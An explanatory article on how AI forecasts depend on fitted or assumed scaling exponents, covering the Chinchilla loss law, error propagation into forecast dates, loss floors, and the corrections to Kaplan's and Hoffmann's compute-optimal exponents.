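# How AI forecasts depend on scaling exponents that were fitted or assumed

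## What is a scaling exponent, and where do forecasts get theirs?

A scaling exponent is a number that describes how fast one quantity changes as another grows. If a hundred times more computation calls for a model ten times larger, the exponent that links model size to computation is one half, because 100^0.5 = 10. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on scaling exponents. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and "compute-centric" models now fall in the 2030s. Compute-centric models project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also call for transparent sensitivity analyses of the core assumptions in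 such models. Those assumptions often include exponents, some of which nobody has measured.

A scaling exponent is the power a in a power law, y = A·x^a, where the constant A sets the overall size of y. If A = 3 and a = 0.5, then y is 3 at x = 1, 30 at x = 100, and 300 at x = 10,000. Multiplying x by a hundred multiplies y by ten, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A + a·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope a on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Changing A moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In the example, the line rises by one factor of ten for every two factors of ten it moves to the right.

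A negative exponent gives a falling line. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a negative exponent for loss, which is a language model's error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When data and computation were plentiful, loss was proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. Halving the loss at the same rate would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

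### The loss law

It could not actually go on like that. Kaplan and colleagues' formula heads for zero as models grow, and they noted themselves that performance has to flatten out before then. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this into the formula that has since become standard:

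L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove. The second term is the penalty for finite model size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Their sum is the reducible loss. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

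Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test the law, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. Most of the loss in both cases is the floor, and scaling can reduce only the remaining 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla.

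In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) explain that total loss curves on logarithmic axes as it nears the floor E, while the reducible part stays straight. A tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), and halving that loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. With the exponents above, halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 11.9 times the tokens. Zhao and Ren add that an exponent describes only the measured family of models over the measured range, a restriction that forecasters easily forget.

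Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, C ≈ 6ND. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the model takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six models and found the two within 10% of each other.

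With a fixed compute budget, a larger model leaves less compute for data. Compute-optimal training is the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss. Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same budget, but Chinchilla, the smaller model trained on more data, had a lower predicted loss and did better on nearly every test the team ran. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss law and minimizing over N gives the best split for any budget. At the minimum, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, because moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer lowers the loss. Solving for N gives another power law, N ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If the two penalties shrink equally fast (α = β), a is one half, and model size and data should grow in proportion.

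### Where the numbers come from

The most direct way to get an exponent is to measure the relation that the forecast extends. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues measured how compute-optimal model size grows with compute. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, found the size with the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a line through those sizes on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line, which is the exponent, was about 0.5. An exponent is fitted if it comes from measuring the relation being forecast, and assumed otherwise, even if there are good reasons for it.

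Some assumed exponents rely heavily on data about a different quantity. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses an exponent for how batch size can grow as models grow, where batch size is the number of tokens a model processes per training step. The paper derives this exponent instead of measuring it. It combines the Chinchilla result that reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/6 with a conjecture that the largest useful batch size varies inversely with reducible loss. Together, these imply that the largest useful batch size grows roughly as compute to the power 1/6. If data grows in proportion to the parameter count N, compute grows as N², so the largest useful batch size grows as N^(1/3). The loss exponent was fitted to data, but the batch size exponent is reliable only if the conjecture is.

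Exponents can also come from theory. When you estimate the bias of a coin from n tosses, the typical error falls as one over the square root of n, an exponent of −0.5. Much of learning theory arrives at −0.5 or −1 for machine learning too. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found the predicted power laws across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35.

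The translation experiment by Hestness and colleagues is their most informative, because they matched it to the theory as closely as they could. With models of fixed size, they got exponents of −0.36 and −0.30. When they let the models grow with the data, as practitioners do, they got about −0.13. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of −0.5, about seven times at −0.35, and some 20,000 times at −0.07. Hestness and colleagues suspected that part of the gap between theory and measurement came from conditions they could not enforce, such as having some model in the family that could represent the truth exactly. Five years later, Hoffmann and colleagues also got fitted values for α and β that were below the one half that theory suggested for both.

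More recent theory is less rigid, but it doesn't give a value for the exponent. In one of Zhao and Ren's derivations, the exponent for data depends on two other exponents, which someone would have to estimate. One describes how rare the useful features of the data are, and the other describes how much each feature matters for prediction.

Forecasters also take exponents from other fields, especially economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as a product of two inputs, cognitive labour and physical inputs (physical labour and capital), each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one. It sets the exponent for cognitive labour at 0.7, based on National Science Foundation data in which labour accounts for around 70% of spending on research and development. Using the spending share this way is standard, because in the textbook version of this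 model an input's share of cost equals its exponent. But the data describe salaried human researchers, while the forecast is about AI systems doing the cognitive labour. The paper acknowledges that cognitive labour and human labour are different things.

That product form is called a Cobb-Douglas production function, and choosing it also fixes a second number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general function with σ as a parameter, and Cobb-Douglas is the special case σ = 1. In that case, multiplying cognitive labour by 1,000 while holding everything else constant multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, and adding more labour continues to increase it. With σ below 1, the scarce input would put a ceiling on research effort.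 A modeller who picks Cobb-Douglas because it is easy to work with implicitly rules out that ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes a σ between 0 and 1 when combining research tasks.

### Why defaults last

Measuring every exponent would remove the need for assumptions, but it would take too much compute. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time on models that are tiny by current standards. Hoffmann and colleagues had hundreds of small runs but only two comparable large ones, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none of intermediate size to check the fitted line. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting the full loss law is especially demanding because it takes well-tuned runs across a broad grid of model sizes and token counts, whereas a curve of loss against compute needs only the best run at each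 compute budget. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph would have needed millions of GPUs to test the limits of very large training runs directly, so they built a theoretical model instead, which seems reasonable.

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models and little into data. Developers followed, and for a while they trained on about 300 billion tokens almost regardless of model size; one model with 530 billion parameters was trained on 270 billion. The Chinchilla result replaced that practice with a rule of thumb that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule implies a scaling exponent of exactly 0.5. If the number of tokens is D = 20N, where N is the number of parameters, then compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N grows as C^0.5. Anyone who applies the rule far beyond the scale of the data is assuming that the exponent is still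 0.5 there.

Reusing a formula is less of a problem when the user refits it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same loss law and the same 6ND to a different type of model, and re-estimates all five constants. Its exponents are therefore fitted, though the functional form is still a convention.

### Two kinds of threshold

How much this matters depends on where a forecast's threshold lies. In many forecasts, the threshold is a level of the quantity being forecast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that moving data within and between chips would start to waste a significant share of the hardware in training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. The largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year when they wrote, which put that point about three years off. If a different exponent raised the threshold tenfold, runs growing at the same rate would reach it 1.6 years later.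 That delay could matter a great deal to someone planning a data centre, but the rest of the forecast would stay the same.

In other forecasts, the threshold is a value of the exponent itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common model of AI systems that improve AI systems, in which capability, Q, grows at the rate k·Q^p. If p is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential, and if p equals 1, it grows exponentially. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord takes as a sign that something outside the model must take effect before then. The σ in Whitfill and Wu's model also has a threshold at 1, so the convenient Cobb-Douglas value, σ = 1, is exactly on the boundary between their two cases. A feedback exponent can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour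 and computing power among the reasons why the elasticity at the core of its feedback loop may fall.

This second kind of threshold is awkward because small differences in p are hard to detect early but have large effects later. If Ord's equation starts at Q = 1 with k = 1, then after one unit of time Q is 2.6 for p = 0.9, 2.7 for p = 1.0 and 2.9 for p = 1.1. These values would be hard to tell apart with a noisy measure of capability. After five units, they are 58, 148 and 1,024. After ten, Q is 1,024 for p = 0.9 and about 22,000 for p = 1.0, and it has gone to infinity for p = 1.1.

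Even the sharp break at p = 1 depends on choosing a power law. Ord shows that if growth is proportional to Q·log Q, capability eventually outgrows every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, which no value of p can produce. Economists tend to regard such a narrow case as vanishingly unlikely. Ord replies that it looks unlikely only to someone who has already assumed Q^p and is drawing p at random, so that judgment comes mostly from the assumed functional form.

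## How far does an error in the exponent move a forecast?

Few forecasts are as sensitive to a small change in the exponent as Ord's equation is at p = 1. For an ordinary power law, simple algebra shows that the effect of a wrong exponent depends a lot on what the forecaster wants to predict. The same error can change the estimated compute needed to reach a target by a factor of more than twenty while moving the estimated date by only two years.

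### Forecasting a quantity at a given scale

Suppose a forecaster has measured a power law up to some scale and knows the value there, y₀. At X times that scale the law gives y₀·X^a, where X is the extrapolation distance. If the exponent is off by Δa, the forecast becomes y₀·X^(a + Δa), and dividing one by the other gives the size of the mistake:

X^(a + Δa) / X^a = X^Δa

The factor by which a forecast is off depends on the error in the exponent and how far the forecast extrapolates, but not on the exponent itself. An exponent that is 0.05 too high makes the forecast 12% too high at ten times the measured scale, 41% too high at a thousand times, and twice as high as it should be at a million times. Doubling the error to 0.1 squares these factors, so the forecast at a million times the measured scale is four times as high as it should be.

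Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, checked this formula in a setting where they knew the true exponent. They study neural networks that estimate a simulation's parameters and are trained on small datasets, then applied to larger ones. The uncertainty of such an estimate normally shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. In one of their test problems it shrinks as n^(−1), but the networks had −1/2 built in. By the formula, the networks' uncertainty should be 1.58 times too wide at 2.5 times the largest training size, and 2.24 times too wide at five times. Sun and colleagues measured 1.56 and 2.21. The networks could in principle have learned to partly correct for the wrong exponent, but evidently they didn't. These extrapolations are very short compared with those in AI forecasting, where extrapolating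 a thousandfold is not unusual.

The same formula limits how far a forecaster can extrapolate. If the forecast can be wrong by a factor of at most c, the largest extrapolation factor is X = c^(1/|Δa|), where Δa is the error in the exponent. Doubling that error reduces X to its square root. If c is 1.5, for example, an exponent error of 0.05 allows extrapolation by a factor of about 3,300, while an error of 0.1 allows a factor of only about 58.

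### Forecasting a date

Many AI forecasts start from a level of performance and estimate how much compute is needed to reach it and when that will happen. If an error rate falls as compute to the power −α, cutting the error rate by a factor of k takes S = k^(1/α) times as much compute. Because the exponent in this formula is 1/α, S is extremely sensitive to α when α is small.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives language models an exponent of 0.1, at which halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources, and calls this "simply unsustainable". By comparison, numerical methods that divide space into a grid typically have an exponent of about 2 and need 1.4 times the resources to halve their error. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of about 1/2 and need four times the resources, which numerical analysts already consider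 poor. The paper's arithmetic is right, but an exponent of 0.13 would lower the figure for language models from 1,024 to 207.

The calendar is more forgiving. If compute grows g-fold a year, it has grown by g^t after t years. Setting g^t equal to k^(1/α) and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln k / (α·ln g)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 1,024-fold scale-up takes 4.3 years and a 207-fold scale-up takes 3.3. Whether either timeline is feasible depends mostly on how long compute can keep growing that fast, which you can't learn from α.

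An older forecast also shows that a very large multiple of compute can take relatively few years to reach. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) extrapolated the compute needed for several benchmark targets. Even under its more optimistic model, reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, would take about 100,000 times as much compute. The paper concluded that nobody was likely to supply that much and that deep learning would need a fundamental redesign. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reported for the largest training runs, compute grows by a factor of 100,000 in eight years. According to the 2020 paper, compute could in theory grow as slowly as the fourth power of performance, so that doubling performance would take 16 times the compute, but the measured scaling was much worse. A forecast that assumed the theoretical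 exponent instead of fitting one would have been far more optimistic.

Because t is proportional to 1/α, a percentage error in α gives roughly the same percentage error in t, in the opposite direction. *Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the general rule for quantities that are products of powers. The rule is a first-order approximation, so it works only for small errors. An α that is 10% too high makes the predicted wait 9% too short, and an α that is 10% too low makes it 11% too long. The effects of larger errors are less symmetrical. An α that is 50% too high shortens the wait by a third, while an α that is 50% too low doubles it.

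Forecasts that compare two power laws are more sensitive to errors in the exponents, because they depend on the difference between the two. Sun and colleagues derive the point where two power laws cross, and their formula has this difference in the denominator, where the formula above has α. If one quantity grows as x^0.5 and another as x^0.4, their ratio grows as x^0.1 and doubles after a 1,024-fold scale-up. If the second exponent is really 0.45, which is only an eighth higher, the difference is halved and the ratio takes about a millionfold scale-up to double.

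### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the error rate of an AI system has to fall by a factor of k = 4 before a company will let it work unsupervised, and training compute grows by a factor of g = 5 a year. Will the error rate fall that far within T = 8 years?

One forecaster assumes α = 0.10 because other people use that value. The crossing time is then 1.386 / (0.10 × 1.609) = 8.6 years, so the answer is no. A second forecaster fits α to data and gets 0.13 with a standard error of 0.02, which puts the crossing at 6.6 years, so the answer is yes. Their disagreement looks much larger in terms of compute, since the first forecaster thinks the target needs a millionfold scale-up and the second a 43,000-fold one.

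The second forecaster's 95% range for α is 0.091 to 0.169, which gives a crossing time between 5.1 and 9.5 years. That interval extends 1.5 years below the central estimate and 2.9 years above it. The first-order rule gives 4.6 to 8.6 years, which is too early at both ends.

A quicker way to see what the answer depends on is to set t equal to T and solve for the exponent. This gives the break-even exponent, the value at which the forecast's conclusion changes:

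α* = ln k / (T·ln g) = 1.386 / (8 × 1.609) = 0.108

If compute grows fivefold a year for eight years, it increases by a factor of about 390,000. For that increase to cut the error rate fourfold, the exponent must be at least 0.108. The assumed exponent is only 7% below this threshold. The fitted exponent is 1.1 standard errors above it, so under a normal distribution the chance that the true exponent exceeds the threshold is about 87%.

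The data do not rule out the first forecaster's 0.10, which lies well inside the fitted range. But by treating it as certain, the first forecaster gives a flat no to a question on which the data favour yes by more than six to one. Other horizons give different results:

| Horizon (years) | Break-even exponent | Answer with α = 0.10 | Answer with α = 0.13 | Chance of yes with α = 0.13 ± 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
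| 6 | 0.144 | No | No | 25% |
| 7 | 0.123 | No | Yes | 64% |
| 8 | 0.108 | No | Yes | 87% |
| 9 | 0.096 | Yes | Yes | 96% |
| 10 | 0.086 | Yes | Yes | 99% |

The two central forecasts disagree only for horizons between 6.6 and 8.6 years. Someone planning ten years ahead would reach the same answer with either exponent. All of these percentages treat k and g as known, but if compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the eight-year chance drops from 87% to 60%, which is a reason to vary several inputs together.

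### Why the error grows with distance from the data

The 87% is also calculated as if today's error rate were known exactly. In practice, a forecaster must estimate both the height and the slope of the line from the same noisy measurements, and some of those measurements affect the estimates far more than others.

Suppose the fitted exponent came from five measurements, each at ten times the compute of the one before. On a logarithmic scale they sit at u = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with their centre at 2. Eight years of growth takes compute to u = 9.6. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the fact that the height of a least-squares line at any point is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weight of measurement j, called its leverage, is

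h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

Here n is the number of measurements, u_j is the position of measurement j, ū is the centre of the data, u* is the position of the forecast, and S is the sum of (u_i − ū)² over all the measurements. In the example S is 10, and the leverages from the smallest scale to the largest are −1.3, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.7. If the measurement at the largest scale is 1% too high, the forecast is 1.7% too high. The same error at the smallest scale tilts the line downward and makes the forecast 1.3% too low. At the middle scale, it raises the whole line, including the forecast, by 0.2%.

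The smallest models are the easiest to mismeasure. Lourie and colleagues trained language models with many random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of these choices came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only four choices per model size, no scaling law was visible, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. A developer who tunes too little will therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models most. Overstating their loss lowers the loss forecast for large models, which makes the forecast too optimistic.

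The leverages also give the standard error of the forecast. If the measurements have independent errors with standard deviation s, their variances add up in proportion to the squared leverages, and the sum simplifies to

standard error = s·√(1/n + (u* − ū)² / S)

This is the formula in Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a chapter of an online statistics course. The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the centre of the data. The second comes from the standard error of the slope, s/√S, multiplied by the distance from the centre. Far from the data the second term dominates, so the standard error grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance. Undoing the logarithm gives X^Δa again, where Δa is now the standard error of the exponent. X is now measured from the centre of the data rather than from the largest run, so it is larger. For a single new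 observation, the scatter of individual points adds 1 under the root.

Penn State's own example is skin cancer mortality by latitude in the United States. The standard error is 2.7 deaths per 10 million people at 40° north, close to the average latitude in the data, and 7.4 at 28° north. Hammett's *Notes on uncertainties in extrapolating a multiple regression* was written for predicting the behaviour of fusion machines from data on other machines. It gives the variance of the forecast more compactly as (s²/n)·(1 + λ²), where λ is the distance from the centre of the data in standard deviations of the data. In the invented example λ is 5.4, so the standard error of the forecast is 5.5 times what it is at the centre.

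A standard error of 0.02 in the slope corresponds here to measurements that scatter by about 16%. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.154 in the base-10 logarithm of the forecast error rate. The central forecast is better than the target by 0.125 on this scale, or 0.8 standard errors, so the chance of meeting the target within eight years is 79% instead of 87%. With only five measurements, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% range is too small. Penn State's formulas use a multiplier that depends on the number of points, about 3.2 for five. This widens the range for the crossing time from 5.1–9.5 years to 4.4–13 years, before counting the uncertainty in the line's height.

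Hammett stresses that the errors in a fitted intercept and slope are generally correlated, so it is easy to get this calculation wrong by varying the two independently, each by its published standard error. In the invented example, if the fitted line falls too steeply, its intercept is too high, because the line still has to pass through the data. The mistake is worst when the data lie far from zero on the logarithmic scale, as training compute does. If the five measurements ran from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, ignoring the correlation would make the standard error of the forecast more than four times too large.

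Penn State recommends the formula only within the range of the data. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) describes a common test for extrapolation in *prediction profiles*, the charts that statisticians use to explore a fitted model. A forecast counts as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage of any point in the data. The forecast's leverage is the sum of the squared leverages, which is 6.0 in the example, while the largest value in the data is 0.6. At that distance, the standard error covers only noise in the measurements and leaves out the possibility that the line bends.

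### The floor

The line can bend if the error rate has a floor. Zhao and Ren point out that estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is coupled to the slope. A higher floor leaves less error for scaling to remove, so the removable part has to fall more steeply to match the same measurements. Their illustration of a forecast band that widens with distance holds the floor fixed, so it omits this uncertainty.

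The invented example shows how much it can matter. Take three curves that agree exactly at the smallest and largest of the five scales, with floors at 0%, 10% and 20% of today's error rate:

| Floor, as a share of today's error rate | Exponent | Required fall in the error above the floor | Crossing time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.130 | 4-fold | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.138 | 6-fold | 8.1 |
| 20% | 0.147 | 16-fold | 11.7 |

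At the five measured scales the curves differ by at most 2.3%, which is too little to detect when the measurements scatter by 16%. Yet the first curve meets the eight-year target comfortably, the second just misses it, and the third misses it by almost four years. The curves with steeper exponents reach the target later, so a higher fitted exponent doesn't by itself imply an earlier date. If the floor is 25% or more, the system would never reach the target, whatever the exponent.

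Lourie and colleagues saw the same instability in real models. They fitted the loss law several times to independent samples of training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied wildly, and at large enough scales the floors determine which of two curves is lower. This affected their comparison of two designs of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture, which differ in whether a normalization step comes before or after each layer's main computation. When they gave each design its own floor, the "after" design seemed to win at scales beyond any they had tested, but with a shared floor the "before" design stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the larger held-out models about equally well, so that test did not show which was right. Lourie and colleagues chose the "before" design because it was easier to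 tune and did better at the sizes they had trained.

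## How well is the exponent of compute-optimal training known?

The best model size N grows with training compute C as N ∝ C^a. Researchers have measured the exponent a often enough to show how well a scaling exponent can be known. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5 two years later. For a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the first value implies a model 155 times larger and the second a model 32 times larger, a 4.9-fold difference. The rest of the increase goes to data, which grows 6.5-fold under the first value and 32-fold under the second. A developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues would cut the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 24, while one who followed Hoffmann and colleagues would leave it unchanged.

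Both teams fitted the exponent to their own training runs, so measuring an exponent is clearly no guarantee of getting it right.

### Why the first value was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it at the start of a run (warmup) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule built for about 130 billion tokens, so in shorter runs the learning rate hardly fell. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look worse than it was.

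Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two datasets of web text. They first copied the Kaplan set-up as closely as they could and then corrected it step by step. For the larger dataset, RefinedWeb, Porian and colleagues report these exponents and the model sizes they imply at Chinchilla's compute budget, with 95% intervals:

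| Set-up | Exponent | Implied best model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan set-up, reproduced | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) |
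| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) |

The largest correction came from counting a language model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of both model size and compute. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It holds 94% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues count in the smallest model they trained, and 8% in the largest. Leaving it out makes a small model's size and compute too low by the same large factor. On a logarithmic plot of model size against compute, this moves the points for small models down and to the left by equal distances, which steepens any line with a slope below 1.

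The warmup was also a problem for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, which at the lowest budgets was at least as much data as the best run should have used in total. Small models needed extra tokens to finish warmup. Once budgets were large enough that this was no longer a problem, the best amount of data grew slowly and the best model size grew fast, which gave a high exponent. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters.

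Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why the earlier one was too high. They attributed the difference to learning-rate decay that didn't match the length of each run, but matching it lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so decay can't be essential to getting the lower exponent.

Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size closed the gap. With the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and adjusted their exponent for batch size, which lowered it from 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but put back the other two errors, the missing layer and the long warmup, they got 0.717. Those two errors are therefore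 the main reason the published value was too high.

Every interval for the exponent in the table is at most 0.03 wide, and none contains the next estimate down. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting to many resampled or perturbed copies of the data. A bootstrap measures how noise affects the fit, but it can't detect a mistake that all the runs share. R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, didn't reveal such a mistake either. It was 0.999 for the reproduced Kaplan set-up, the highest of the five.

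The implied model sizes differ so much because the extrapolation is so long. Chinchilla's compute budget is about 23,000 times the largest budget in these experiments, so a difference of 0.338 in the exponent alone produces a 30-fold difference in model size. The full gap between 3 trillion and 77 billion parameters is about 40-fold, and only the lower figure is close to Chinchilla's actual size.

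The estimate of 0.497 also has weaknesses. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, though after checking their tuning results they expected only a small effect. On the second dataset, OpenWebText2, where they did no tuning, the exponent was 0.518 (0.49–0.54). Their experiments were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The three problems they corrected all shrink with scale, since the last layer is a tiny share of a large model and a fixed warmup is a small share of a long run. This is why the problems distorted the slope so badly. An error of the same size at every scale would have shifted the line without tilting it.

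### The interval that was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Picking the model size with the lowest loss at each point along their training curves gave 0.50, fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget gave 0.49, and fitting the whole loss law gave 0.46. The team regarded these as comparable, but the third estimate implied a best model of 40 billion parameters for the Gopher budget, well below Chinchilla's 70 billion. The third estimate's interval, meant to cover the middle 80% of bootstrap estimates, ran from 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001, compared with 0.014 for the first method.

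Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the third fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They rebuilt the data from the file of a scatter plot in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five, all large models trained on very little data, because their losses were far too high for the law to fit.

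Their refit gives an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. The refit used 240 runs, so the published interval would require about 600,000 (or closer to 500,000 without rounding the width up to 0.05). Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500.

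Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the problems with the published fit, one of which was rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this difference changes the data penalty by 13%. Rounding explains nearly nine tenths of the difference in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, between the published law and the refit.

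The other cause was that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, which made the error small enough to trigger the optimizer's stopping rule too early. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, with their parameters barely changed from their starting values, so they agreed with one another almost perfectly. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed this explanation.

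We can use the loss law to check how much the early stop mattered. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean the model was too large and had too little data. With the refitted constants, the two products are within 3% of each other. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter were therefore about right, and the ratio of about 70 implied by the published law was wrong. Any timeline forecast that uses the published constants has the same error.

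The refitted interval stays wide when losses are not read from colours, so noise from that step does not explain its width. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded 115 runs from the coordinates stored in the file of a figure that plots loss on an axis. Their exponent is about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. These runs still come from the original experiments, so the agreement does not show whether another team's models would give the same exponent.

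Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the one solution they had already found, instead of fitting each resampled dataset independently. This is probably the same fault that Besiroglu and colleagues described. A shared starting point does little harm if the optimizer goes on to find the best fit for each dataset, but if it stops almost at once, every refit gives nearly the same answer.

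### How the fitting method changes the answer

The parabola method remains the usual choice after the refits. Meta used it for Llama 3, and DeepSeek used it for its early models. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the method can give wrong answers even on simulated data without noise. When α and β differ, the true curve of loss against model size is lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola, which is symmetric, misses the true minimum.

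In the simplest case, this does not affect the exponent. If the experimenter tests the same range of sizes around the true minimum at every budget, the parabola misses the minimum by the same factor each time, which shifts the fitted line without changing its slope. With Chinchilla's published α and β and a wide range of sizes, the predicted number of tokens is about 5% too low. When one of α and β is three times the other, it is 23% too low.

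The fitted exponent is wrong when the range of tested model sizes drifts relative to the loss minimum as compute grows. Experimenters have to guess where the minimum is when they choose the range, and the guess may be good at small budgets and poor at large ones. The parabola's error then changes with compute, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Czech and colleagues see signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, but they don't estimate how much it changed those exponents.

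Refitting the Llama 3 data with parabolas reproduces Meta's published result, which is equivalent to a = 0.463. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, this fit gives about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss law. Following it would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. Removing badly centred points, and budgets where the curve was almost flat, eliminated nearly all of the difference. A 60% error in the amount of data wastes so little compute because loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and data. A poorly known exponent is therefore less of a problem for developers than for a forecaster who needs the model size itself.

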